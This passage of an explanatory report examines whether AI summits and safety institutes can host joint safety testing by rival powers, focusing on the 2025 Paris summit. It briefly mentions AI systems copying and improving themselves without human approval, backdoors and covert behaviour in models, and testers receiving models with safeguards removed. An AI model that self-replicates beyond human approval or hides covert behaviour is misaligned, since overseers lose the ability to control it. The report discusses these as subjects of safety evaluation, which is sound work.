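# Can international AI summits and safety institutes include rival powers? The Paris AI Action Summit and the search for a neutral technical forum

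## What AI summits and safety institutes do, and what a neutral forum would require

AI summits are international meetings at which heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers discuss the most capable AI systems and what governments should do about them. The United Kingdom held the first in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since. Over the same years, governments have founded AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. American and Chinese officials both attended the first summit, but China was not among the governments that agreed at the second to link their institutes in a network. Technical experts from rival states could still come to share safety tests and results through summits or institutes, but that depends a good deal on what each can do.

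### What a summit produces

AI summits cannot make law. Their best-known product is a declaration, which governments endorse publicly but which creates no legal duty. The wording is correspondingly loose. In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries resolve to work together on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, but repeatedly qualify their promises with "as appropriate". They do commit to the premise that many "risks arising from AI are inherently international in nature".

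Companies also make pledges at summits. At Seoul, 16 firms from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Leading developers were to publish safety frameworks explaining how they will measure the risks of their strongest models before the next summit. Such pledges are voluntary, and companies can be slow to act on them. At Bletchley, four developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, cited a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of the four had yet to give the British institute that access.

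A summit can also commission research. After Bletchley, ministers told the UK Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning, would lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. That work became the International AI Safety Report.

| Summit | Date | Host | Stated theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Next steps for the safe development of frontier AI |
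| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | People, planet and progress |

Each host sets its own agenda. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says Britain called the first summit specifically to plan for the safe development of frontier AI. The summit six months later covered safety alongside two other themes. Meetings that change host and subject every time are poorly suited to running a testing programme, which needs the same people, methods and equipment for years, so that work has gone to the safety institutes.

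### What a safety institute does

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In October 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI remains the more familiar name. The change followed President Trump's order that federal agencies replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". For now the order defines the new term as the same set of technologies, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

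According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute's staff write guidelines for measuring and securing AI systems, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. They also work on testing methods, and in November 2026 the institute asked for public comment on a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much better a person can do a task with a model than without it.

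An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Suppose an institute wants to know how well a model can break into computer systems. Its testers build 40 small practice networks, each with a known flaw and a hidden file that contains a code word. They give the model a command line, a description of the goal and a time limit. A run succeeds only if the model returns the code word. The testers run the model ten times on each network, so if it succeeds in 120 of the 400 runs, it scores 30%. A benchmark is an evaluation whose tasks and scoring rule stay fixed so that testers can compare models.

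That 30% also depends on how hard the testers tried. Elicitation means using techniques that draw the strongest performance out of a model during a test. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which markedly improved results on many tasks. If a better prompt and better software tools raised the successes in the example from 120 to 180, the score would go from 30% to 45% with no change to the model. Two institutes can therefore report different scores for the same system and both be right, so they need to share their testing methods to compare results.

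Safety institutes also have to protect their tests. When test questions end up in a model's training data, its score rises for reasons that have little to do with ability. Bucknall and colleagues list this problem among the weaknesses of current evaluations. An institute therefore has good reason to keep its best tasks private, even from partners.

An institute also needs access to the model it wants to test. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour, anyone with enough computing power can test it. CAISI used published weights in 2026 to assess GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Before release, the weights are on the developer's own machines, and an institute needs permission to test the model. In the United States, CAISI gets this permission through voluntary agreements. It announced new ones with Google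 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the new ones brought the number of developers to five, as The Decoder reported in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models the public had never seen. NIST said that developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions because when a model refuses to help with an attack, they learn about its safeguards but very little about its skill. Evaluators from across the US government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

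This is a relationship between companies and their own government, and much of it is closed to outsiders. CBS News reported in September 2026, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had still not published the voluntary testing framework it had completed in August. A company that lends an unguarded model to CAISI has not agreed to let Chinese experts examine it, and few companies would probably agree to that if asked.

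### Agreeing on goals and working together

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination from collaboration, which diplomats tend to conflate. They define coordination as several parties acknowledging a shared view, or agreeing on common goals and then pursuing them independently. In collaboration, the parties pursue the goals jointly. "Cooperation" covers both. They acknowledge that scholars have not settled on these meanings, but the distinction is useful.

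Bucknall and colleagues' example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, which ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed. In the text, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the ministers reaffirmed their intent to guide AI towards good uses and planned to share best practices and evaluation datasets through their institutes, again "as appropriate". Signing it did not require them to arrange any tests. Their example of collaboration is the joint exercise in which the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, which required the two staffs to work together.

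At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union said they aimed to build an international network "among key partners", a phrase describing a group that chooses its members. Under their declaration, members might share information about models and their risks, report safety incidents, and swap evaluations or write them together. This became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which in late 2025 took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have since run joint tests.

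Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 means official talks between governments, such as the meeting on AI that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva in May 2024. Track 2 means talks between unofficial experts, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. At one of these meetings, in Venice, participants singled out research on verification (ways to check whether a claim about an AI system is true) as something the two sides could work on together. Track 2 experts can speak more freely because nothing they say is binding, but for the same reason they cannot promise access to a model or commit a ministry to act on a result. Safety institutes do not fit neatly into either track. Their technical staff could hold the kind of conversation that scientists hold on track 2, but they work for the state, so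 a meeting between an American and a Chinese institute would be official whatever its agenda.

### Why rivals might share safety work, and why they might refuse

The simplest reason for rival states to share safety methods is that harm from AI crosses borders. A criminal in one country can use a model from a second to attack a hospital in a third. Bucknall and colleagues argue that if a state found a reliable way to stop an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval, it would benefit from its rivals using the method too, provided that sharing it revealed no commercial or military secrets.

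The United States shared safety technology with a rival in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, the devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons themselves. It is less clear that AI safety techniques can be shared without revealing sensitive information about the AI systems they are used on.

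Rivals may also want to avoid misreading one another. Under the Open Skies Treaty, governments let other members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft with standardised sensors over their territory, so that each could see what the others were doing. AI test results might serve a similar purpose if both sides trusted the method. Rivals could also pool some expertise, because testing a model in many languages takes people who know those languages and their cultures, and no single institute has them all.

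But rival states also fear that cooperation would give away an advantage or expose secrets. Elicitation techniques, which help testers find the limits of a model, may also help developers build better products, so a state that believes it is ahead has reason to keep its techniques to itself. A serious study of what AI-driven attacks could do to a country's power grid or banks requires detailed knowledge of how those systems work, which no government wants to give an adversary.

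The institutes' own instructions also make it harder to work with rivals. According to NIST, CAISI must assess "adversary" systems, look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in them, and help secure American dominance of international standards. None of this forbids its staff to compare methods with Chinese counterparts, but those counterparts would know they were dealing with an office that treats Chinese models as a possible threat.

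### Four questions for a neutral forum

A neutral technical forum would be open to rival powers, and no one side would control the tests, the access or the use of results. Four questions help judge how close a given summit, report or joint test has come to this.

1. Who may take part?
2. Who designs and runs the tests?
3. Who gets access to the models and the test data?
4. Who controls how the results are used?

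Participation is the easiest to observe because hosts publish lists of countries, but these lists can mislead. A country may send diplomats but not the people who could discuss a test, and an observer may hear the results of work it had no say in.

Control over test design matters because choosing the tasks means deciding what counts as a danger. One government may care most about biological weapons and another about political content. The choices of tasks, languages and elicitation methods also largely determine the scores, so a rival that had no part in those choices has an easy reason to reject the results.

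Rivals would have to settle two conflicting demands for access. Testers want to see the model, which belongs to a developer, while developers and other testers may want to see the test data, which loses its value if it leaks. Secure computing environments may help. Bucknall and colleagues point to early demonstrations of environments in which evaluators can run a test without revealing its contents.

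A company can use a test score to repair its model, but a government can use the same score as grounds to ban a foreign model, and a competitor can use it as a target to beat. NIST says its agreements with developers both encourage voluntary product improvements and inform the government about "the state of international AI competition". A rival power asked to contribute its own models would want to know beforehand how the results would be used.

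A venue can do well on one criterion and badly on the others. The United States and China both attended the Bletchley summit, but they agreed only on a text. The testers who had real access to o1 before its release came from the United States and Britain, which are close allies.

The next summit will use neutrality as a selling point. In January 2026, before the New Delhi meeting opened, Switzerland offered to host it, as Rediff reported in *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). In June an article in ThePrint, an Indian news site, linked the name "Geneva AI Summit" to inclusivity and neutrality. The government has since appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to run the preparations and has promised that sponsors' money will not affect the agenda or the political outcomes. A neutral host can invite both rivals and treat them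 alike, which largely settles who takes part but does not settle the question of testing. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) mentions partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that should outlast the event, but not model testing.

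## The Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

In February 2025, two years ahead of the planned Geneva summit, France tried an open invitation. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, including a Chinese vice premier and the American vice president, and France deliberately made safety one subject among several. China signed the final declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The summit can be seen as a failure, because France diluted safety and two leading AI states still refused to sign, or as evidence that a wider agenda brings rivals in, because China signed. Both interpretations depend on why each government acted as it did and on whether experts from rival states did any technical work together in Paris.

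### Why France changed the agenda

France signed the Bletchley summit's declaration but never shared the summit's focus on the risks of frontier models. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, looked for the reasons in a report by France's government-appointed AI commission. The commission's leader was also organising the Paris summit. Its members largely dismissed the extreme risks as hype and suspected that talk of them served to justify barriers protecting the leading companies, most of them American, from newcomers.

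The French commission had in mind a US executive order that required American providers of computing infrastructure to tell their government when foreign customers trained powerful models. The US government presented this as a safety measure, but the commission saw it as an attempt to slow foreign developers, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American dominance. However, Pouget pointed out that the United States had also imposed reporting duties on its own AI companies.

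France had commercial reasons to think this way. Its leading AI company, Mistral, was valuable and growing, and its strategy relied largely on open-source models, which outsiders can download and adapt. France had also nearly caused the European Union's AI Act to fail by trying to weaken its rules for powerful models. But President Emmanuel Macron had been promoting openness in AI since at least 2018, years before Mistral existed, and had long argued for a European "third way" between the United States and China. Pouget thought the message would appeal to many countries, because their biggest worry about AI was missing out on it. He also thought France would need its own answer to frontier risks, since denying them would antagonise allies.

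The commission preferred to talk about other dangers: concentrated power over AI systems, disruption to jobs, and the loss of languages and cultures. The summit's agenda was similar. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists its five themes as AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global AI governance. Anne Bouverot, Macron's AI envoy, promised a tone that would be "neither catastrophising, nor naive" in an interview with the news agency AFP (Fortune, 2025).

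Safety was part of the summit's preparations. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, the co-chairs of the summit's governance working group, describes seven months of meetings among 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The participants mapped who was governing what in AI and looked for points of consensus. Their remit ran from technical standards to public policy and included safety frameworks, but their work was far from a programme of tests.

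Investment was a larger part of the event. Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, then announced a European total of €200 billion. Several governments also backed a $400 million partnership for public-interest AI in areas such as healthcare. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet compared the French ambition for the summit to the UN's climate conferences, where almost every government attends and hundreds of other groups hold events around the negotiations.

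### Who came, and who stayed at home

Britain had capped the Bletchley summit at about 100 people from 30 countries. *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's assessment for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the guest list had grown since then, which helped France attract investment but made consensus much harder.

China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a member of the Communist Party's Politburo, as President Xi Jinping's special representative "at the invitation of the host", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Zhang Guoqing to Attend the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025). France and China had been preparing for some time. *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, cites the joint statement they issued when Xi visited France in May 2024.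 In Paris, Zhang said China was willing to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share achievements in AI (State Council, 2025). After attending several side events, Geopolitechs described the official Chinese delegation as "quite low-key" despite its rank.

Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation. A few days before the summit, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the Trump administration had cancelled plans to send officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, including representatives of the US AI Safety Institute. Its sources were three unnamed people, two close to the planning and one briefed on it. The institute and both departments did not immediately comment. A spokesperson for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy named two officials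 from that office who would attend, Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan, which is consistent with the report but does not confirm it.

If Reuters' sources were right, the United States had policy advisers in Paris but nobody from the body that tests AI models for the government. This absence also mattered to the international network of safety institutes, which the United States then chaired. Chinese experts who wanted to discuss evaluation methods could still meet American academics and company staff, but they could not arrange an exchange between governments through them.

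### What the declaration contains

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) sets out six priorities for its signatories: making AI more accessible and reducing digital divides; keeping it open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy; encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration; steering its effects on work; making it environmentally sustainable; and reinforcing international cooperation on governance. A note at the top limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

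The statement covers safety in a short paragraph near the end. The signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. They also promise to keep working on transparency and on risks to information integrity (broadly, the spread of false or manipulated content). They do not mention dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, the safety institutes or the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio's panel had published less than two weeks earlier.

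The signatories look mainly to the United Nations for international governance. They reaffirm their commitment to starting two UN initiatives, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and say existing efforts should complement rather than duplicate one another. They also cite work by the OECD, the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe and the African Union. The statement includes no procedure for a government to share a safety test with a rival, and it gives no body the job of arranging this.

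The more practical commitments concerned other subjects. Nine countries founded a platform and incubator for public interest AI: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Neither the United States nor China was among them. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and backed a network of observatories on AI and jobs.

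Published counts of the signatories differ. An early list of 58 countries includes Estonia twice, so it names only 57. CSIS counts 61 "countries and regional blocs", while Climate Action counts 63 signatories, including the European Union and the African Union Commission alongside 61 countries. Late additions explain at least some of the difference. On the final day the Élysée, the French president's office, said more countries might still join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Research bodies, campaign groups and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, also signed.

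China, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all signed. Eight of the ten countries that had agreed in Seoul to build the institutes' network signed in Paris. Britain and the United States, which had the strongest testing institutes, did not.

Most of the bargaining over the summit statement was finished before the leaders arrived. EU governments unanimously agreed to endorse it on the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Technical discussions in Paris the following week therefore had little chance of shaping what the leaders signed.

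### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused

The US government "declined to set out its reasons", according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. The available explanations are second-hand. Caroli wrote that the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who attended the summit, discusses the American demands in a RUSI commentary, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* He cites a *Times* report that Washington had insisted on leaving out existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it), AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. If the report is right, France met one of the three demands, since the final text omits existential risk but refers repeatedly to the UN and to sustainability.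 French officials were not keen to discuss existential risk anyway, so American pressure may have had little to do with that omission.

Vance's speech is the best guide to the administration's thinking, although he did not discuss the declaration in making his argument. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said early on that he had come to talk about opportunity, and that AI safety had been "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He then made four points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States the partner of choice; excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off; American AI would stay free of ideological bias; and the administration would favour growth that helped workers.

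US Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that the loudest demands for safety regulation often come from companies that already dominate the market, so governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. He cited the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, as an example of harmful regulation, saying that smaller firms face heavy compliance costs or the risk of huge fines, and that some block European users.

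Vance and the French commission both suspected that warnings about safety could protect the strongest companies from competition. But the French were worried about American companies, while Vance wanted those companies to keep their lead and objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on them. The shared suspicion made it easier for both governments to make safety less prominent.

Vance's point has some force as an argument about law, because a licensing system or a long compliance process can favour a large company with hundreds of lawyers. It is much weaker as an argument against joint testing, because two government institutes can compare their methods without requiring anything of a start-up.

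The passage on foreign adversaries was a bigger obstacle. Vance said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities". He warned other governments that partnering with such regimes never benefits them in the long run. He did not name China there, but he mentioned subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, and observers understood that he meant China. His examples involve buying technology and then depending on the seller, a dependence that agreeing on a safety test does not create. Still, the speech offered little encouragement to any American official who wanted to propose technical exchanges with China.

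Vance said that the United States wanted to work with all the countries present in a "spirit of openness and collaboration". He left before von der Leyen spoke and missed Macron's closing address. DW reported that Macron used the address to agree with Vance about cutting red tape but defended regulation as a condition of trust.

In July 2025 the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote to a member of the House of Lords to explain why Britain had not signed the Leaders' Declaration. She said Britain "agreed with much of" it, but ministers felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. Her reasons match those the government gave in February, at the time of the summit.

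Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington, but the prime minister's spokesman said "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who told the broadcaster that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

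He had a point, since Britain had signed vague declarations before, including the one it wrote at Bletchley. The restriction to civil uses cannot explain the refusal either, if earlier summits worked under the same limit. The complaint makes more sense as a reaction to the Paris signatories leaving out dangers that governments had discussed at Bletchley, where they considered how civilian models might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Britain's renaming of its own institute days later also supports this reading. Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Washington.

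### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio on open models

On 10 February the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, held a side event with a session called "Advancing the Science of AI Safety". The panel included Bengio, the American social scientist Alondra Nelson, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain who now works at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

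Fu began by thanking Bengio for his "very, very long" safety report. She said the Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages and she had not finished it. After this teasing, the two disagreed about open-source AI in an exchange that BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* described as heated.

Fu accepted that open models carry risks, but argued that openness makes AI safer because many more people can look for and fix faults. She said that most of the large American developers keep their models closed, and that this lack of transparency "makes people nervous". Her own account, *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the Center for International Security and Strategy at her university, Tsinghua, links openness to a Chinese belief in developing technology to benefit people.

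Bengio objected that criminals can use open models too. A developer that runs a closed model on its own computers can block a dangerous user or correct a fault for everyone at once. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, and people who have them can try to remove the safeguards. But Bengio conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, than in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

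Publishing a model's weights helps both honest examiners and criminals, and the balance depends on what the model can do. If it is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, the benefits of inspection probably outweigh the danger. If it could give an attacker serious help, a single irreversible release may do more harm than outside inspection can prevent. Someone has to test the model to find out which kind it is, ideally before the release.

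Open weights also give rivals some of the access they need to examine each other's models, as CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2 illustrates. A Chinese institute has no equivalent way to examine the inner workings of a closed American model. In calling for openness, Fu was partly arguing for a rule that would require China's developers to give up little and American companies to give up much more. Fu observes in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* that Chinese developers already predominantly favour open source.

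The South China Morning Post quoted Fu as saying, "Realistically, many are not optimistic about US-China AI collaboration." She recalled meeting Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in Beijing in 2019. She had told them that people could keep AI under control if the two countries worked together, but that the machines were more likely to win if the countries used AI against each other. She blamed American efforts to block China's technological progress for the hostile atmosphere, and said geopolitical interference had become a safety concern, alongside the risks from developing and using AI.

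American officials would answer that they restrict technology exports because China may use the technology for military purposes. Fu's complaint does not address that concern. But the two sides can cooperate on technical work without agreeing on who started the dispute, and Fu and Bengio at least agreed that outsiders find faults more easily in a model they can inspect.

Fu also said that China now had a government-supported network equivalent to the foreign safety institutes. This was CnAISDA, which several Chinese institutions launched around the time of the summit.

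### Technical safety work in Paris

There was plenty of safety discussion in Paris, but most of it took place outside the main hall. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "excised" risk rather than "deprioritised" it. Participants hastily booked hotel rooms for presentations on emerging security threats and on companies' safety frameworks, while discussion of the *International AI Safety Report* took place in a back room. Campos and Touzet remembered banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

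The lack of a session on company frameworks was a particular loss. At Seoul, developers had promised to publish their frameworks in time for the Paris summit, so it was the obvious place to compare them. Caroli found that many had kept the promise, but none presented its framework at the official event. Companies preferred to show new products there. At such a session, representatives of rival states could have asked the companies how they chose their danger thresholds and what tests they used, without needing access to any models.

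Two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul commitments, as did two more American companies, the chipmaker Nvidia and the start-up Magic. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, had signed the year before. Geopolitechs reported that the organisers updated the list on their website two days before the summit without announcing it. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, signing the same commitments was coordination between Chinese and American companies but not collaboration.

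Around 100 side events took place over about ten days. Some of those on safety were substantial:

- On 6 and 7 February the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference, with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell among those attending, as Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* records.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, hosted an informal discussion. A participant's account in University of York's *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* says it showed the need for international collaboration on AI safety.
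- On 11 February Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, held a conference with Microsoft and other partners on AI evaluation and the lessons it could take from other high-stakes industries. Bengio presented the safety report there.

Campos and Touzet thought the side events showed a year's progress in technical and governance research on AI risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that Chinese experts in Paris called for cooperation. So specialists from rival states met, and some shared a stage. These commentators, CSIS and Geopolitechs describe unofficial (track 2) conversations alongside an official (track 1) meeting. None of them describes American and Chinese experts running an evaluation together in Paris, exchanging test data or planning a joint study.

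The nearest thing to joint testing took place outside the summit, in an exercise that members of the safety institutes' network ran in early 2025. China was not a member. Geopolitechs reported that the Chinese side saw the network as an American attempt to standardise testing within the West and so create a de facto regulatory system that excluded China. Some Chinese experts feared that China would respond with its own standards, and that AI governance would split into blocs as internet and data governance had. The complaint is about who controls test design, and the official summit had no session on that question.

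### Did the wider agenda fail, or bring China in?

The programme and the declaration give critics good evidence that France diluted the summit's focus on safety. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, called Paris a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, urged governments not to sign. Chinese attendees also noticed the change, and some told Geopolitechs that the safety debate might cool until scientists had stronger evidence that existential risks were imminent or already occurring.

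It is harder to blame that dilution for both refusals. Britain might well have signed a declaration that dealt seriously with security threats. But Caroli judged that the Trump administration, which had taken office three weeks before the summit, agreed with Macron's shift from risks towards opportunity, investment and lighter regulation. Its reported objections were to inclusion, diversity, the environment and multilateral bodies. A return to the Bletchley agenda would have removed some of what it objected to, but would also have restored the talk of extreme risk that it reportedly wanted to keep out.

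China had attended Bletchley and signed its declaration when the whole subject was frontier risk, as Fu reminded her audience in Paris. A wider agenda was therefore not necessary to secure China's participation, though it may have made the visit more attractive. China had led a UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, adopted in July 2024 with the support of more than 140 countries according to Tsinghua CISS, and the Paris signatories endorsed the same cause. They also favoured open models "in compliance with countries frameworks", wording that suits a government with both a strong open-source industry and strict controls on content. But France had also spent months courting China directly, and a personal invitation from Macron's government may explain Zhang's presence just as well.

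The summit's broad agenda did bring some Chinese and Western companies together. Baidu and Lenovo became founding members of a French-led alliance on sustainable AI, alongside 35 technology companies from the United States and Europe. Energy use is less sensitive than cyberattacks, and companies can discuss it without revealing much about what their best models can do. There is no sign that the alliance led its members to take up safety testing.

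The text's references to inclusion, sustainability and the UN probably helped win support from China and many developing countries, but they were also reportedly what put the Americans off. A host that adds subjects to please one rival can easily give the other a reason to refuse. A technical forum can leave those subjects out, because countries don't need to agree on them to share an evaluation method.

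France's best defence is that it was not trying to build a technical forum. Most countries have no frontier developer or testing institute, so a summit devoted to the dangers of models built elsewhere offers them little. Paris gave them investment contacts, public interest projects and a say in the declaration. The ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, was fairly favourable, describing the summit's approach to safety as pragmatic and focused on "tools not rules". This argument is a fair defence of the guest list, but it does less to explain why France could not also have given the safety institutes a morning session on the official programme.

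As a step towards a neutral technical forum, the Paris summit did well on participation but barely began to meet the other requirements. Rival governments sent high-level representatives, and China signed a joint statement. The official summit did not involve designing joint tests, so nobody had to negotiate access to models or decide who would control the results.

Observers disagreed about what should come next. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits and a focus on existing UN and multilateral commitments instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned against trying to steer the next summit in India back to Bletchley's goals, because mixing extreme risk with AI acceleration and inclusion would weaken the work on each. He wanted separate channels for security risks, with technical experts closely involved. He argued that a narrow process would require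 fewer regulations and so have a better chance of American support.

His plan starts with the United States and Britain, then expands to other allies, perhaps through the institutes' network. China would join separately, with help from a country such as Singapore that has good relations with both sides. He identifies a common interest in defence against criminals and other non-state groups, since China, the United States and Britain all have far more digital infrastructure to protect than any such group does. This is a plausible place to begin, but the order is a weakness because the allies would already have chosen the tests by the time China joined, which is what Chinese experts were complaining about in Paris.

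Campos and Touzet relayed a proposal from an Oxford report to split future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and another, with more participants, for public interest uses. They suggested a new forum if that failed, and pointed to a 1955 conference in Geneva. Governments on both sides of the Cold War sent technical staff there to share knowledge about civilian nuclear power. The discussion of benefits drew attention to safety and helped create a lasting forum for nuclear governance.

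The precedent partly supports the French idea that rivals will meet to discuss benefits before they are ready to discuss dangers. But in 1955 the benefits were a technical subject, and governments sent people who understood it. In Paris the benefits were largely a matter for investors and heads of government, and the United States had reportedly told its testers not to attend.

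## Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi: who was invited and who signed

In Paris, China signed the summit's main text and the United States refused. Nine months earlier, in Seoul, the United States had signed the ministers' statement and China had not. Both countries signed at Bletchley in 2023 and again in New Delhi in 2026. Four summits are too few to prove a rule, but they allow a rough check of whether a host has to choose between many signatures and a strong text on safety.

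### The dispute over inviting China to Bletchley

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's invitation to China drew criticism from many people, including members of his own party, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to reconsider, stressing the need to work with allies.

In the letter, which The Independent quoted, Truss argued that the security concerns behind Britain's decision to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company, from its 5G network should also have guided the guest list. She added that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit.

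The argument about trust is a weak objection to signing a declaration with China that creates no legal duties, because China could hardly break it in a way that left Britain worse off. The security argument is stronger once governments go beyond declarations. A joint testing programme would teach Chinese officials something about the models and how British experts examine them, and Truss's concern about Huawei was about roughly that kind of access.

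In a speech a week before the summit, Sunak defended the invitation, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" the leading AI powers (quoted in LBC, *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority*).

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. The list of confirmed attendees in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. The list does not include Russia.

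*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reports that Wu called at the summit for collaboration to reduce the unintended harms of frontier models. He also wanted AI technologies made available to the public "on open source terms", according to a later opinion article in the South China Morning Post. Fu Ying made much the same case for openness in Paris 15 months after the summit.

### A declaration for everyone and a testing plan for allies

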